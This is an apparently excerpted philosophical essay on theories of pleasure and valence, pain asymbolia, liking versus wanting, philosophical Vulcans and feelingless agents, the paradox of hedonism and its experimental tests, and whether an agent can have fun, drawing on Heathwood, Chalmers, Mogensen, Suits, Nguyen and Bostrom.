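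On Heathwood's own theory, a sensation is a pleasure at a given time if and only if the person having it wants that particular sensation, for its own sake, to be occurring at that time. Wanting it for some other reason isn't enough, since someone who cleans a cut with alcohol may want the sting as a sign that the alcohol is working. The person must also want the sensation while having it. A man may long to taste the sugary cereal of his childhood and then find it much too sweet. Finally, the desire must be about the very sensation he is having. Someone could wish he were smelling roses while smelling them without knowing it, and the smell would give him no pleasure.

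Thomas Aquinas thought it impossible to want what one already has. If he were right, this theory would imply that there are no pleasures. Heathwood replies with the example of a man whose dirty car is standing in the rain. When somebody suggests he must wish it were in the garage, he says he wants it where it is.

Feldman offers a harder case, in which a scientist makes himself dizzy for his research and gradually comes to want the dizziness for its own sake, though it may still not be pleasant. Heathwood answers that anyone who wanted dizziness in this way would like it, and that to like a sensation is to find it pleasant. He compares readers who doubt this to his mother, who finds spicy food painful but would be wrong to infer that he doesn't enjoy it.

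This is less convincing when somebody wants a sensation, such as pins and needles, because it is interesting. Heathwood says such a person doesn't want the sensation for its own sake, because she can give a reason for wanting it. But people also say they want a sensation because it is pleasant. Heathwood reads this as a prediction that they will want the sensation once they have it. He admits that his theory reverses the natural order at the moment of enjoyment, so that a massage feels pleasant because we want the sensation, not the other way round. He accepts this reversal because he sees no better explanation of what pleasures have in common.

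Bramble (2020), in *Unknown pleasures*, objects that people can have pleasures and pains they are entirely unaware of at the time. A woman may realise only when her fridge stops humming that the noise had been bothering her all evening. It is hard to see how she could have had an attitude towards something she was unaware of. Heathwood and Feldman have given very different answers to this objection, and Bramble thinks neither succeeds.

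The dispute matters for an agent that is indifferent to its experiences. Let *a(s)* be how much the agent wants an experience *s* for its own sake while having it, with a negative number if it wants *s* to stop. Let *v(s)* be the valence of *s*, with a positive number if *s* is pleasant. For sensations, Heathwood's theory implies that

*v(s) > 0* exactly when *a(s) > 0*.

On a felt-quality theory, *v(s)* depends only on how *s* feels, so *v(s)* might be 5 when *a(s)* is 0. The table shows the consequences for an agent's sensations.

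| The agent | If pleasure is a felt quality | If pleasure is a wanted sensation |
|---|---|---|
| Is indifferent to all its sensations | It may feel pleasure without caring about it | It feels no sensory pleasure |
| Has only neutral sensations | It may still want some of them for their own sake | It wants none of them for their own sake |

Neither theory implies that the agent is unconscious. On Heathwood's theory, a sensation must occur before anyone can form the kind of desire that makes it a pleasure, so an agent that never formed such desires could still see red. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gilbert Ryle similarly observed that we may enjoy a sensation less, or not at all, while its quality and intensity stay much the same. For example, a fifth slice of cake can taste as sweet as the first but give no pleasure.

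### Pain asymbolia

In rare cases, brain damage seems to produce pain without unpleasantness, which is harder to imagine than sweetness without pleasure. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described this effect in 1928 and called it pain asymbolia. In 1988, Marcelo Berthier and colleagues reported six patients with damage that included the insula, a region of cortex deep inside the side of the brain. These patients could recognise a painful stimulus, but they didn't pull away from it normally, and some smiled or laughed during the tests. They also reacted little to threatening gestures.

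According to Duval and Klein (2025), Nikola Grahek introduced philosophers to the condition. He thought it was the only straightforward case of severe pain that isn't unpleasant at all and that the patient shows no sign of wanting to avoid. He suggested it might be "pure pain". If he is right, both *a(s)* and *v(s)* can be zero for a pain.

*Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?* sets out a neurological explanation that fits Grahek's view. Normal pain has a sensory component, which represents something like damage to the body, and an unpleasant component, which comes from the brain's limbic system. Damage to the back of the insula stops the brain from combining the two. The patient still recognises the remaining sensation as pain, but it is no longer unpleasant and no longer motivates them.

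In *What pain asymbolia really shows*, Klein thinks Grahek has misdescribed the condition. Klein's view is that asymbolics feel normal pain but have lost a general capacity to care whether their bodies are harmed, so cuts and burns no longer matter to them. This explains why they also ignore threats. If only their pain had changed, they should still flinch at a raised fist, which hasn't hurt them yet.

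The philosopher David Bain combines parts of both views. He agrees that asymbolics don't care about their bodies, but thinks this makes their pain abnormal too, because it no longer represents bodily damage as bad for them. *When Pain Isn't Painful*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, considers another possibility, that the pain is as unpleasant as ever and the patients have stopped minding it. But they speak as if their pain isn't unpleasant. Philip Gerrans compares asymbolia to depersonalisation, a condition in which people feel detached from their own experiences. On his account, asymbolics feel pain but don't feel that it matters to them as the person it is happening to.

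The possibility that patients still feel unpleasant pain but have stopped minding it is the most relevant to theories of pleasure. Such a pain would be a counterexample to Heathwood's theory and would fit Bramble's. The patients' remarks count against this possibility, but they are brief, and doctors have described only a small number of patients. Some philosophers have questioned whether asymbolics feel pain at all, though Duval and Klein maintain that they do.

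On every interpretation, the patients are awake, see the needle and can talk about what they feel. But they have not lost all valence, and some seem to find the tests funny. It doesn't follow that consciousness could survive if nothing felt good or bad, because it might survive the loss of any one kind of valence but not the loss of all of them.

### Liking and wanting

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish between liking something and wanting it. They measure liking in rats by watching the rats' faces. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, and human babies react similarly. Berridge and Robinson found that rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in parts of the brain would not eat, and would have starved if nobody had fed them. But when sugar reached their tongues, they licked their lips as much as normal rats did.

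Wanting can also occur without liking. In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein electrically stimulated the lateral hypothalamus of rats, which made them eat eagerly. The stimulation didn't increase the rats' signs of enjoying sugar, and it sometimes increased their signs of disgust. Olds and Milner's rats may likewise have worked hard for stimulation they didn't enjoy.

Berridge often puts "liking" in quotation marks, because a rat that licks its lips doesn't necessarily feel anything. People can also respond to good and bad without noticing. In 2005, Piotr Winkielman and colleagues showed people happy or angry faces too briefly for them to see consciously. Thirsty people poured and drank more after the happy faces, although they reported no change in how they felt. So "liking" in this sense differs from valence, which an agent feels.

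On Heathwood's theory, every sensory pleasure involves a desire, but by "desire" he means only favouring something, which an animal might do without any urge to act. A rat that enjoys sugar but won't cross its cage to get it therefore need not refute the theory, since it could favour the taste in its mouth without being motivated to look for more.

### People with electrodes

Rats can't tell us whether they value a feeling or only want the stimulus, but a few human patients whose brain electrodes raised the same question could describe what happened.

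In 1972, the psychiatrist Robert Heath and his colleague Charles Moan reported on a young man known as B-19, who had epilepsy and severe depression. One of their aims was to make him heterosexual, which few doctors would now defend. They let him press a button that sent current into his septal area, the region where Olds and Milner first found that rats would stimulate themselves. He pressed it up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session. Moan and Heath described him as overwhelmed by euphoria, and he protested when they disconnected him.

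Berridge has questioned whether B-19 felt much pleasure. The current aroused him sexually and made him want to keep pressing, which it could have done while giving him little pleasure. The published account mentions pleasure, though, so he may have felt some but wanted the current far more than he enjoyed it. The number of presses doesn't show how much he enjoyed it, and the description of his feelings comes from researchers who hoped the treatment would work.

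Russell Portenoy and colleagues reported a clearer case of wanting in 1986. A 48-year-old woman had an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain, and found that it also gave her erotic sensations, though not orgasms. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting to wash or look after her family. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. The sensations often came with anxiety. She begged her family to keep the device from her, then demanded it back.

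If she had valued the feeling above everything else, she would have had no reason to ask her family for help, so the electrode had changed her behavior more than her values. She probably enjoyed some of the stimulation, but like Armstrong with his news habit, she wanted it much more strongly than she valued having it.

In 2012, Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins described a German man with an electrode implanted to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. He became happier as his doctors raised the voltage. At a high setting he found the happiness overwhelming, so they agreed on a lower one. The next day he asked for a slightly higher setting so that he would feel a bit happier in the coming weeks, but his doctor refused.

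This man seems to have valued the feeling itself. He could compare the settings and gave a sensible reason for his request. He also cared about more than pleasure, or he would not have rejected the highest voltage. His request was more like one from someone with mixed values than one from Niven's wirehead.

These patients' cases show that how hard someone works for an experience is a poor guide to how good it feels, although none of them was indifferent to experience. By the same reasoning, an agent that never does anything to get pleasant experiences might still have them.

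### Philosophical Vulcans

No known patient has lost all pleasure and displeasure, so the argument about such agents relies on imaginary ones. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers describes philosophical Vulcans, who perceive, think and act consciously but to whom nothing feels good or bad. The Vulcans of *Star Trek*, by contrast, can feel pain and have learned to control their emotions. A philosophical Vulcan won't eat a meal just for enjoyment, though it may spend its life advancing science because it judges science to be important. Chalmers would hate to become one because its experience would be so impoverished.

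Some people partly resemble an agent that does not value its qualia. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, can't feel physical pain and has little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but she feels plenty of joy. People with anhedonia, which often accompanies severe depression, feel little pleasure but may feel very miserable. Damage to the basal ganglia can leave patients sitting for hours without doing anything, apparently without boredom or distress, and they say that their minds are blank. They answer when spoken to and can often do what they are asked. Their feelings seem very faint, but nobody knows whether they are entirely absent.

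A sceptic might say that every conscious state has some valence, so Vulcans are impossible. Chalmers replies that many everyday perceptions and thoughts seem to have none. He adds that scientific models of emotion allow states to be positive, negative or neutral, and that if there are positive and negative states, it is hard to deny a neutral point between them.

This makes Vulcans plausible but doesn't prove that they are possible. An ordinary person having a neutral experience can still feel pleasure and pain at other times, whereas a Vulcan never can. The sceptic may say that this capacity is necessary for consciousness even when the person isn't using it. But the sceptic then needs to explain why nobody could consciously see a grey lorry without being able to enjoy or dislike something else.

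Another objection is that Vulcans would have no desires. On some theories, desiring something means being disposed to feel pleased at getting it or at the prospect of getting it. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds, although he doesn't want to hear anything and sees nothing good in what he does. Declan Smithies argues that this man doesn't really desire to turn on radios, and that without feelings nobody has any reason to act. Chalmers answers that Vulcans are different because they think their goals are worth pursuing. He also cites evidence that wanting and liking can each occur without the other.

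Chalmers's answer is persuasive about goals, although the rats in those experiments had not lost the capacity for both. Even if Smithies were right that Vulcans want nothing, it would not follow that they can't see or think.

According to Chalmers, Luke Roelofs holds that a being matters morally if it has conscious states that motivate it, whether feelings or judgements of value. Vulcans qualify because they consciously pursue what they think important. Chalmers finds this view much more plausible than requiring pleasure and pain, but worries that it leaves out a being that thinks about mathematics all day and has no motives at all. Roelofs could include such a being if it wanted to go on thinking. If thinking just happened to it, like a dream, it would be conscious without valence or motivation, and Chalmers isn't sure whether that is possible.

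Whether a Vulcan is conscious, whether its life can go well for it and whether it matters morally are separate questions. *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies* (2024) points out that people who think valence is essential may mean that it is necessary for well-being, for moral status, for a certain kind of value in the mind, or for all of these. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's travel. He asks us to imagine people whose pleasures and pains are extremely faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it would be strange if the tiny step from faint feelings to none meant that they no longer mattered. This argument is about moral status and assumes that Vulcans are conscious.

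### Does experience have to matter to somebody?

Axel Cleeremans and Catherine Tallon-Baudry argue in *Consciousness matters* (2022) that experiences have value for the agent that has them, and that this value explains why conscious agents seek some things and avoid others. They ask why we would do anything at all if doing it did nothing to us. Experience may also act as a common currency for comparing different options. A tired man, for example, might choose between a meal and a nap by comparing how good each would feel.

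Experience may have evolved because it helped animals choose, but that doesn't mean every conscious being must care about its experience. A feather in a hat is still a feather, though it no longer does what feathers evolved to do. To show that a conscious being without this concern (a Vulcan) is impossible, one would have to show that caring about one's experience is part of being conscious.

The common currency doesn't establish this either. The paperclip program assigned one number to running its factory and another to rewriting its records, then compared them, and nothing suggests that it felt anything. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry could reply that the program doesn't really prefer anything, because the result makes no difference to it. If they're right, their argument concerns what an agent needs to care about something, and a Vulcan might be conscious without caring in that sense.

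The neuropsychologist Mark Solms makes the stronger claim in *The Hidden Spring* (2021) that feeling is the basic form of consciousness, and that seeing and thinking become conscious only with its help. An animal has to keep its temperature, oxygen level and other bodily states within a safe range. On his account, moving away from that range feels bad and returning to it feels good, so the animal knows how it is doing and can decide what to do next. If he is right, a being for which nothing ever felt good or bad would have no experiences.

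Solms relies partly on evidence from brain damage. Very small injuries to the upper brainstem, which helps to regulate the body and produce emotion, can put a person in a coma, but people can lose large areas of cortex and stay awake. Some children born with almost no cortex wake and sleep, and smile and cry in response to what happens around them.

This is good evidence that human consciousness depends on the brainstem. It is weaker evidence that consciousness depends on feeling, because the same part of the brain also keeps the cortex awake, so damage there could end consciousness even if consciousness doesn't depend on feeling. The children's smiles, like the rats' lip-licking, are behaviour from which observers infer a feeling.

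Solms also argues that the brain can perceive and think unconsciously, whereas an unconscious feeling would be a contradiction. But an unconscious experience of red would be a contradiction too. The brain can register that something is red without experiencing red, and Winkielman's experiment with faces suggests that it can register that something is good without feeling pleasure. So neither colour nor valence seems more closely tied to consciousness than the other.

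Suppose a surgeon could gradually remove Nora's capacity for pleasure and displeasure. If Solms is right, she would stop experiencing the blue of the sky when she lost the last of her feelings, whereas on Chalmers's view the sky would still look blue to her, but she would no longer care. Depressed people still see the world, though some say it looks grey. Nobody has observed a person lose this capacity completely, so the cases known so far can't decide between the two views.

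### Judgement without feeling

Even if a Vulcan is possible, it is unclear how much it would be conscious of. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) describes an imaginary agent called Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She reflects on what to do, makes reasonably accurate judgements about what is valuable and acts on them. Mogensen argues that these abilities are enough to make her autonomous (she governs her own thoughts and actions) and that none of them requires feelings.

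Mogensen doesn't think this is enough to give Artemis well-being. Most theories of what makes a life good for someone require some capacity for feeling, and he finds it plausible that nothing can be good for a person if she never responds to it emotionally. His example is Stan, a successful lawyer who believes that life in a small town would be best for him but feels glum whenever he visits one. Mogensen thinks Stan is wrong about this. Artemis has no emotional response to anything, so on this view she could complete all her projects and be no better off.

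This is controversial, because some philosophers think knowledge or achievement can be good for people however they feel about it. Mogensen answers that Artemis may also be unable to have some of these goods, but admits that he can't show this for all of them. He also thinks we could wrong Artemis even if we couldn't harm her. Secretly adding meat to a vegan's stew is wrong even if it benefits the vegan, because it overrides a decision that was hers to make. For the same reason, he thinks it would be wrong to kill agents like Artemis to give a hamster a treat.

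The description of Artemis leaves open whether she is conscious. If she isn't, she has no qualia to value or ignore. Mogensen considers several reasons to think that an autonomous agent would be conscious. On global workspace theories, information becomes conscious when a central store makes it available to the many specialised parts of a mind. Artemis may need something like this to act on all her reasons together, because otherwise different parts of her mind might pursue different plans. On higher-order theories, a mental state becomes conscious when the mind represents that state. Artemis may need to represent her own desires to ask whether she should act on them.

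Artemis may also need conscious perception to have justified beliefs about the world. When you look out at a snow-covered garden, the way it looks to you seems to be part of what justifies your belief that it has snowed. People with blindsight, who have damage to the visual parts of the brain, can often guess correctly where an object is without any experience of seeing it, but Mogensen thinks they aren't justified in believing that it is there.

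Mogensen makes these arguments tentatively. Artemis might coordinate her thoughts without the kind of workspace the theories describe, or represent her desires in a way that doesn't make them conscious. But the arguments don't require her to feel pleasure or pain. If a global workspace is enough for consciousness, an agent that has one can be conscious even if nothing feels good or bad to it. Solms would deny that a workspace without feeling is enough.

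Mogensen and Chalmers both think the question may become practical, because engineers have a better idea of how to build perception and reasoning than how to build feeling. Several theories also hold that emotions depend on sensing the state of one's own body, and a computer program may not have a body. A machine that could perceive and reason but had no emotions could report that it had seen a red light and had no feelings about it. No one could tell from the report alone whether the machine had experienced the red or only detected it.

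## Could such an agent have fun?

A woman absorbed in a close game of chess is a clear example of someone having fun. She is pursuing a goal, the pursuit feels good, and she is glad that it does. Other cases have only some of these features.

| Case | Pursues a goal | Feels good at the time | Glad of the experience | Fun? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A close game of chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A climb in freezing rain | Yes | No | Afterwards | Not at the time |
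| A prank the joker is ashamed of | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A roller coaster | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A hot bath | No | Yes | Yes | Hardly |

Fun has to feel good, at least most of the time. Climbers call a miserable day on a mountain "type two fun" if they enjoy having done it, but this is partly a joke, because the day itself wasn't fun. Being glad to have had the experience seems less important. The joker wishes he hadn't enjoyed his prank, but he did enjoy it. A toddler chasing pigeons has fun, though she probably has no opinion about her experience.

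The roller coaster and the bath get the same answers in the first three columns, but people would call the roller coaster fun and the bath relaxing. The rider reacts to one thing after another even though she has no goal, while hardly anything happens in a bath. So fun seems to require some involvement in events, and pursuing a goal is the most common kind of involvement.

Suppose two people are climbing the same mountain. One is the traveller who cares only about how her days feel, so she has qualia-only values. The other is a botanist who wants only to save a rare fern that grows near the summit. She has ordinary feelings but gives them no weight.

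### The paradox of hedonism

The traveller climbs only to have fun, but many philosophers have thought that this would make her the less likely of the two to have it. John Stuart Mill describes in his *Autobiography* how, at twenty, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about at once. He realised that he wouldn't, and fell into a long depression. "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so," he wrote, and he came to believe that people become happy by aiming at something other than their own happiness, such as an art or the good of others.

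Sidgwick used hunting to illustrate what he called the paradox of hedonism. A man who keeps his mind on his own enjoyment never feels the full excitement of the chase. Butler's argument about egoism suggests why, since a person who wanted only pleasure would miss the pleasures that come from wanting other things and getting them.

Sidgwick thought that seeking pleasure could still work, but that a sensible hedonist would put the aim out of mind much of the time. The traveller could decide in the evening which mountains she enjoys most, and think only about the route while she climbs. The philosopher Peter Railton later described a "sophisticated hedonist" who also cares about his friends for their own sake. He seldom thinks about his own happiness, but he would change his way of life if another would make him happier.

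In *Explaining the Paradox of Hedonism*, Dietz (2018) discusses two common explanations of the paradox and adds a third. The common ones are that people are bad at predicting what will make them happy, and that the greatest pleasures come from special goods that a hedonist can't enjoy. Friendship is a plausible example of such a good, if its pleasures depend on caring about the friend.

Dietz's own explanation combines a theory of pleasure with the requirement that a rational person have evidence for a belief before forming it. Roughly, the theory says that being pleased consists in wanting something for its own sake and believing that you have it. The botanist can be pleased when she sees new leaves on the fern. But the traveller wants only pleasure, so to be pleased she must believe that she is pleased. Nothing makes this belief true until she holds it, so she has no evidence for it beforehand.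 The explanation depends on this theory of pleasure, and it fails if a warm bath can feel good whatever the bather believes.

The paradox doesn't refute hedonism as a theory of what is good for people. A doctor can think that sleep is good for a patient and still advise him not to lie awake trying to sleep. Dietz (2021), in *How to use the paradox of hedonism*, nevertheless bases an objection to hedonism on it. He argues that the paradox is also a problem for theories on which a good life consists in satisfying one's desires, though he thinks sophisticated versions of both theories can avoid it.

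### Experiments on trying to be happy

In *The pursuit and assessment of happiness may be self-defeating*, Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein (2003) played people Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, whose discords make it hard to say whether it is pleasant. One group just listened, another tried to feel as happy as possible, a third continually moved a slider to show how happy they felt, and a fourth did both. Everyone rated their happiness and mood before and after the music. Using the slider lowered people's ratings of their happiness, while trying to be happy mainly lowered their ratings of their mood.

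The people with the slider may not have felt worse than the others. They may have noticed more accurately how they felt, while people who just listened assumed the music had cheered them up. Schooler and his colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call their results preliminary.

They also asked 475 people in the last week of 1999 how much they expected to enjoy New Year's Eve, and later asked how much they had enjoyed it. Eighty-three per cent were disappointed. On a ten-point scale, enjoyment fell short of expectations by an average of 2.43 points among people who had planned a big party, 1.57 among those who had planned a small celebration and 0.9 among those who had planned none. But someone who expected 9 and got 6.57 would still have had a better night than someone who expected 5 and got 4.1. The survey is therefore better evidence that high hopes lead to disappointment than that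 pursuing happiness makes people unhappy.

In *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Happy?* (2011), Mauss, Tamir and colleagues suspected that disappointment causes the paradox. Being disappointed with her own happiness makes a person less happy, whereas a student who is disappointed with her marks can still get good ones. This should happen mostly when things are going well, because people don't expect to be happy after bad news.

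Their first study surveyed 59 women in the Denver area who had been through something stressful in the previous six months. It measured how much they valued happiness with seven statements. One of these, that things matter to the respondent only as far as they affect her own happiness, comes close to expressing qualia-only values. Among women under relatively little stress, those who valued happiness more had worse moods, were less satisfied with their lives and had more symptoms of depression. In this group, valuing happiness one standard deviation more went with a balance of good and bad moods about three-quarters of a standard deviation worse. There was no clear link among the most stressed women.

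The second study was an experiment with 69 women. Some read a fake newspaper article about the benefits of happiness, and the rest read the same article with "making accurate judgments" in place of happiness. Each woman then watched a two-minute film, either of a figure skater winning a gold medal or of a husband losing his wife. Reading about happiness made no significant difference to how the women felt about the sad film. But among the 35 who saw the skater, those who had read about happiness reported a less positive balance of emotions. They also rated their disappointment at 3.1 on a nine-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the others.

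These results fit the theory, but the groups were small and included no men. The article also praised happiness partly for making people successful, healthy and popular. Women who believed this may have wanted happiness as a means to those things, unlike the traveller.

Later studies have qualified the paradox. Yuna Ferguson and Kennon Sheldon objected that *The Rite of Spring* is a poor choice for anyone trying to cheer up. Jarrett (2013) reports in *Can you will yourself happier?* that they had 167 people listen for twelve minutes to either Stravinsky or a lively piece by Aaron Copland. Half tried to improve their mood, and the other half were told not to try. Those who tried while listening to Copland ended up in the best mood of the four groups, but trying made no such difference with Stravinsky.

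In a second experiment, 68 people visited the laboratory five times over two weeks to hear music they had chosen from a list. Those who tried to become happier succeeded, unlike those who concentrated on the music. Jarrett points out that the second group started slightly happier and may have had less room to improve. *The role of intentions in the pursuit of happiness* (Ferguson, 2010) describes an earlier study with the opposite result, in which happiness rose more among people who did not intend to raise it.

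Questionnaire studies also give mixed results. Hansenne (2021), in *Valuing Happiness is Not a Good Way of Pursuing Happiness*, surveyed 683 people and found that those who valued happiness highly tended to be more depressed and lonely. But *Psychological inflexibility and valuing happiness*, which studied a sample of Spanish women, found an overall link between valuing happiness and only one of three measures of well-being, the amount of negative emotion.

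One reason for the disagreement may be that the usual questionnaire combines two attitudes. *Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness* (Zerwas, Ford and colleagues, 2024) separated them in five samples totaling 1,815 people. Some people aspire to happiness, meaning they consider it very important. Others are concerned about it, so they worry when they don't feel happy, or suspect that something is wrong with them. In the three samples used to study well-being, the average correlation with well-being was −0.44 for concern and only −0.05 for aspiration. People who were concerned about their happiness also tended to feel bad about their feelings during the best event of their day.

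The statement closest to qualia-only values belongs to the harmless scale, aspiring to happiness. This is mildly encouraging for the traveller, who may be able to care only about her feelings and still enjoy her climb, as long as she doesn't keep checking whether she is enjoying it enough. It also suggests that being disappointed in an experience can spoil the fun, even though people can have fun without being glad of the experience.

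None of these studies tested anyone who wanted only pleasure. The participants had friends, ambitions and tastes in music, and most of the research is about what happens when such people also try to be happy or worry about it. Butler's point is about a person who wants nothing but pleasure, and experiments on ordinary people can't show how she would fare.

### Wanting to win for the sake of playing

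Games offer the traveller a way around the paradox. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer tries to get a ball into a hole. The easiest way would be to carry it there and drop it in, but the rules require her to hit it with a club from hundreds of yards away. She accepts this inefficient method because otherwise she couldn't play golf. If she dropped the ball in by hand, it would end up in the same place, but she wouldn't have succeeded at golf.

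Sidgwick noticed that players don't usually care about winning before they start. They want the excitement of a contest, and to get it they have to develop a temporary desire to win. In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this striving play. A striving player takes up the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle, whereas an achievement player wants the struggle because it may lead to a win.

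Nguyen's evidence for striving play includes what he calls stupid games, such as Twister, in which players put their hands and feet on coloured spots until somebody falls over. Falling over is the best part of the game, but it is funny only if the players are really trying to stay up. Someone who wanted only to win would hate falling over.

Suppose the traveller and an equally good opponent play chess in a mountain hut. If she cares about winning, the contest gives her 8 units of enjoyment, a win adds 4 and a loss takes away 4. If she attends to her own enjoyment instead, she gets only 2 units whatever happens. Caring about winning is therefore worth

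*8 + 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 8*,

and even if she loses, she gets 4 units, which is more than 2. So her qualia-only values give her a reason to want something other than qualia for an hour.

During the game, her goal concerns the world. She wants to checkmate her opponent, and if she learned that he had been letting her win, the game would be spoiled. But she wants this because of how it feels to play. If the game became tedious, she would happily abandon it, much as Railton's hedonist would change his way of life. Within a single activity, she can thus adopt a goal about the world because of a value that concerns only her experience.

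Other striving players value the struggle itself as well as the feeling of it. Nguyen emphasises the beauty that players find in their own decisions and movements. A chess player, for example, may want her escape from a difficult position to actually be ingenious. Neither she nor the traveller cares about winning for its own sake, but she would refuse a drug that gave her only the feeling of having played brilliantly, and the traveller would take it.

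### A wire that produces the feeling of fun

An electrode might let the traveller skip the game. Whether it would free her from the paradox depends on which explanation of the paradox is right. If people fail to find pleasure because they are bad at predicting what will please them, a reliable electrode would solve the problem. If the best pleasures depend on caring about goods such as friendship, the electrode would have to produce the same feeling in someone who didn't care. That should be possible if pleasure is a felt quality with a cause in the brain.

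On Dietz's explanation, electrical current alone may not be enough to please the traveller. If being pleased consists in wanting something and believing that you have it, the electrode would have to make her want something besides pleasure and then believe that she was getting it. For example, it might make her long to reach a summit and feel sure that she was nearly there. That would be more like Nozick's tank than Niven's droud, and it would work by making her care about something other than pleasure, as Mill recommended.

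The electrode might also stop her from monitoring her happiness if the pleasure was too strong for her to feel disappointed. With a weaker current, she might still wonder whether a higher setting would be better.

Even if the electrode worked, the traveller would not necessarily be having fun, because she could feel amused, or feel as though she were winning, while lying still and playing nothing. Nozick's tank is a less clear case. A man in the tank who works out a chess problem is pursuing a goal and may actually solve it, so he can have fun in the full sense even though the board is an illusion. If he only has the impression of having solved it, he has the feeling without the pursuit. The traveller need not care about this distinction, since she values the feeling whether or not it counts as fun.

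### Having fun without valuing it

The botanist can have the first part of fun, because she has a goal and pursues it by climbing to the fern, clearing the brambles around it and building a little wall to keep out the goats. She also avoids the paradox, because she doesn't ask herself whether she is happy. Whether her day feels good depends on what pleasure is.

On a felt-quality theory like Bramble's, she can enjoy the cold air and the view without caring that she does. If Carruthers is right that pleasure presents its object as good, she can also enjoy her work, because the object of her pleasure is a healthy fern.

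On Heathwood's theory, the botanist gets no sensory pleasure from the mountain air if she never wants a sensation for its own sake. But people can also be pleased that something is so, which Heathwood explains as believing something they want to be true. The botanist wants the fern to live and can see its new leaves, so on his theory she is pleased that it is growing. Whether this counts as fun depends on whether being pleased in this way has to feel like anything.

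She might be glad that enjoying the climb kept her from giving up, but she would not be glad of the experience for its own sake. She can still have fun without that, as the toddler with the pigeons does. One of Chalmers's philosophical Vulcans could protect the fern just as conscientiously, but nothing would ever feel good to it, so it would lack the one part of fun that seems essential.

But the botanist won't do anything to protect her fun. Suppose the fern has an 80 per cent chance of surviving if she spends the summer clearing brambles on the mountain, and an 81 per cent chance if she spends it filling in grant applications. She will choose the applications, even if she would love being on the mountain and hate being in the office. The traveller would choose the mountain. A person with mixed values might choose it too, unless the applications made a much bigger difference to the fern.

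### Is pleasure without activity enough?

The fern, and everything else that people now work for, might one day need nobody's help. In a series of essays from 2008 and 2009, Yudkowsky proposed a "fun theory" about what would make such a future worth living in. One essay, *High Challenge*, argues that improving life means giving people better challenges, not removing every difficulty. So he would not consider a future of effortless pleasure a success.

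Another of Yudkowsky's essays, *Complex Novelty*, discusses a character in a Greg Egan novel who alters his own mind so that he loves carving table legs, and carves them by the thousand. The man has a goal, enjoys pursuing it and is glad that he does, so he is having fun by the three-part definition. Yudkowsky thinks something important is missing because the man has stopped learning anything new, so his fun theory requires more than meeting that definition. A defender of the carver could say that Yudkowsky is expressing his own taste for novelty, a taste the carver has lost and doesn't miss.

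The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a similar future in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He imagines that machines do all useful work better than people can, and that technology also makes much of our leisure unnecessary. Nobody would need to exercise to stay fit, for example, if a pill worked as well. People could also easily cure boredom by altering their own minds. But Bostrom distinguishes feeling bored from having a life that really is boring, and curing the feeling might not change the life.

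He names five things that could still make such a life good. The first is pleasure, and he warns readers not to dismiss it, because a life of intense and lasting pleasure may be far better than they imagine. The second is richer experience, in which the pleasure comes with understanding or an appreciation of beauty. The others are activities people do for their own sake, purposes they invent, and purposes that come from their ties to other people and traditions.

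In Bostrom's view, pleasure without activity could be very good, but people have reasons to want more. If technology can provide all the pleasure anyone could want, adding a game or a friendship need not reduce it. For someone who values such things as well as pleasure, a life with both would then be better, even if she thought pleasure was by far the most important part.

Invented purposes work much as Suits's games do. If a machine could put the traveller on the summit in a second, she could set herself the goal of getting there on foot, and the machine couldn't do that for her. Purposes that come from other people don't need an artificial rule. If Nora's sister wants a birthday song that Nora wrote herself, a better song by a machine won't do. Nora would have a song to get right, and could enjoy getting it right, even though there was no shortage of songs.

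The botanist, by contrast, would have nothing left to work for once machines had made the fern safe. She could take up chess or climb the mountain for amusement, but she would see no reason to, because she gives her own enjoyment no weight.
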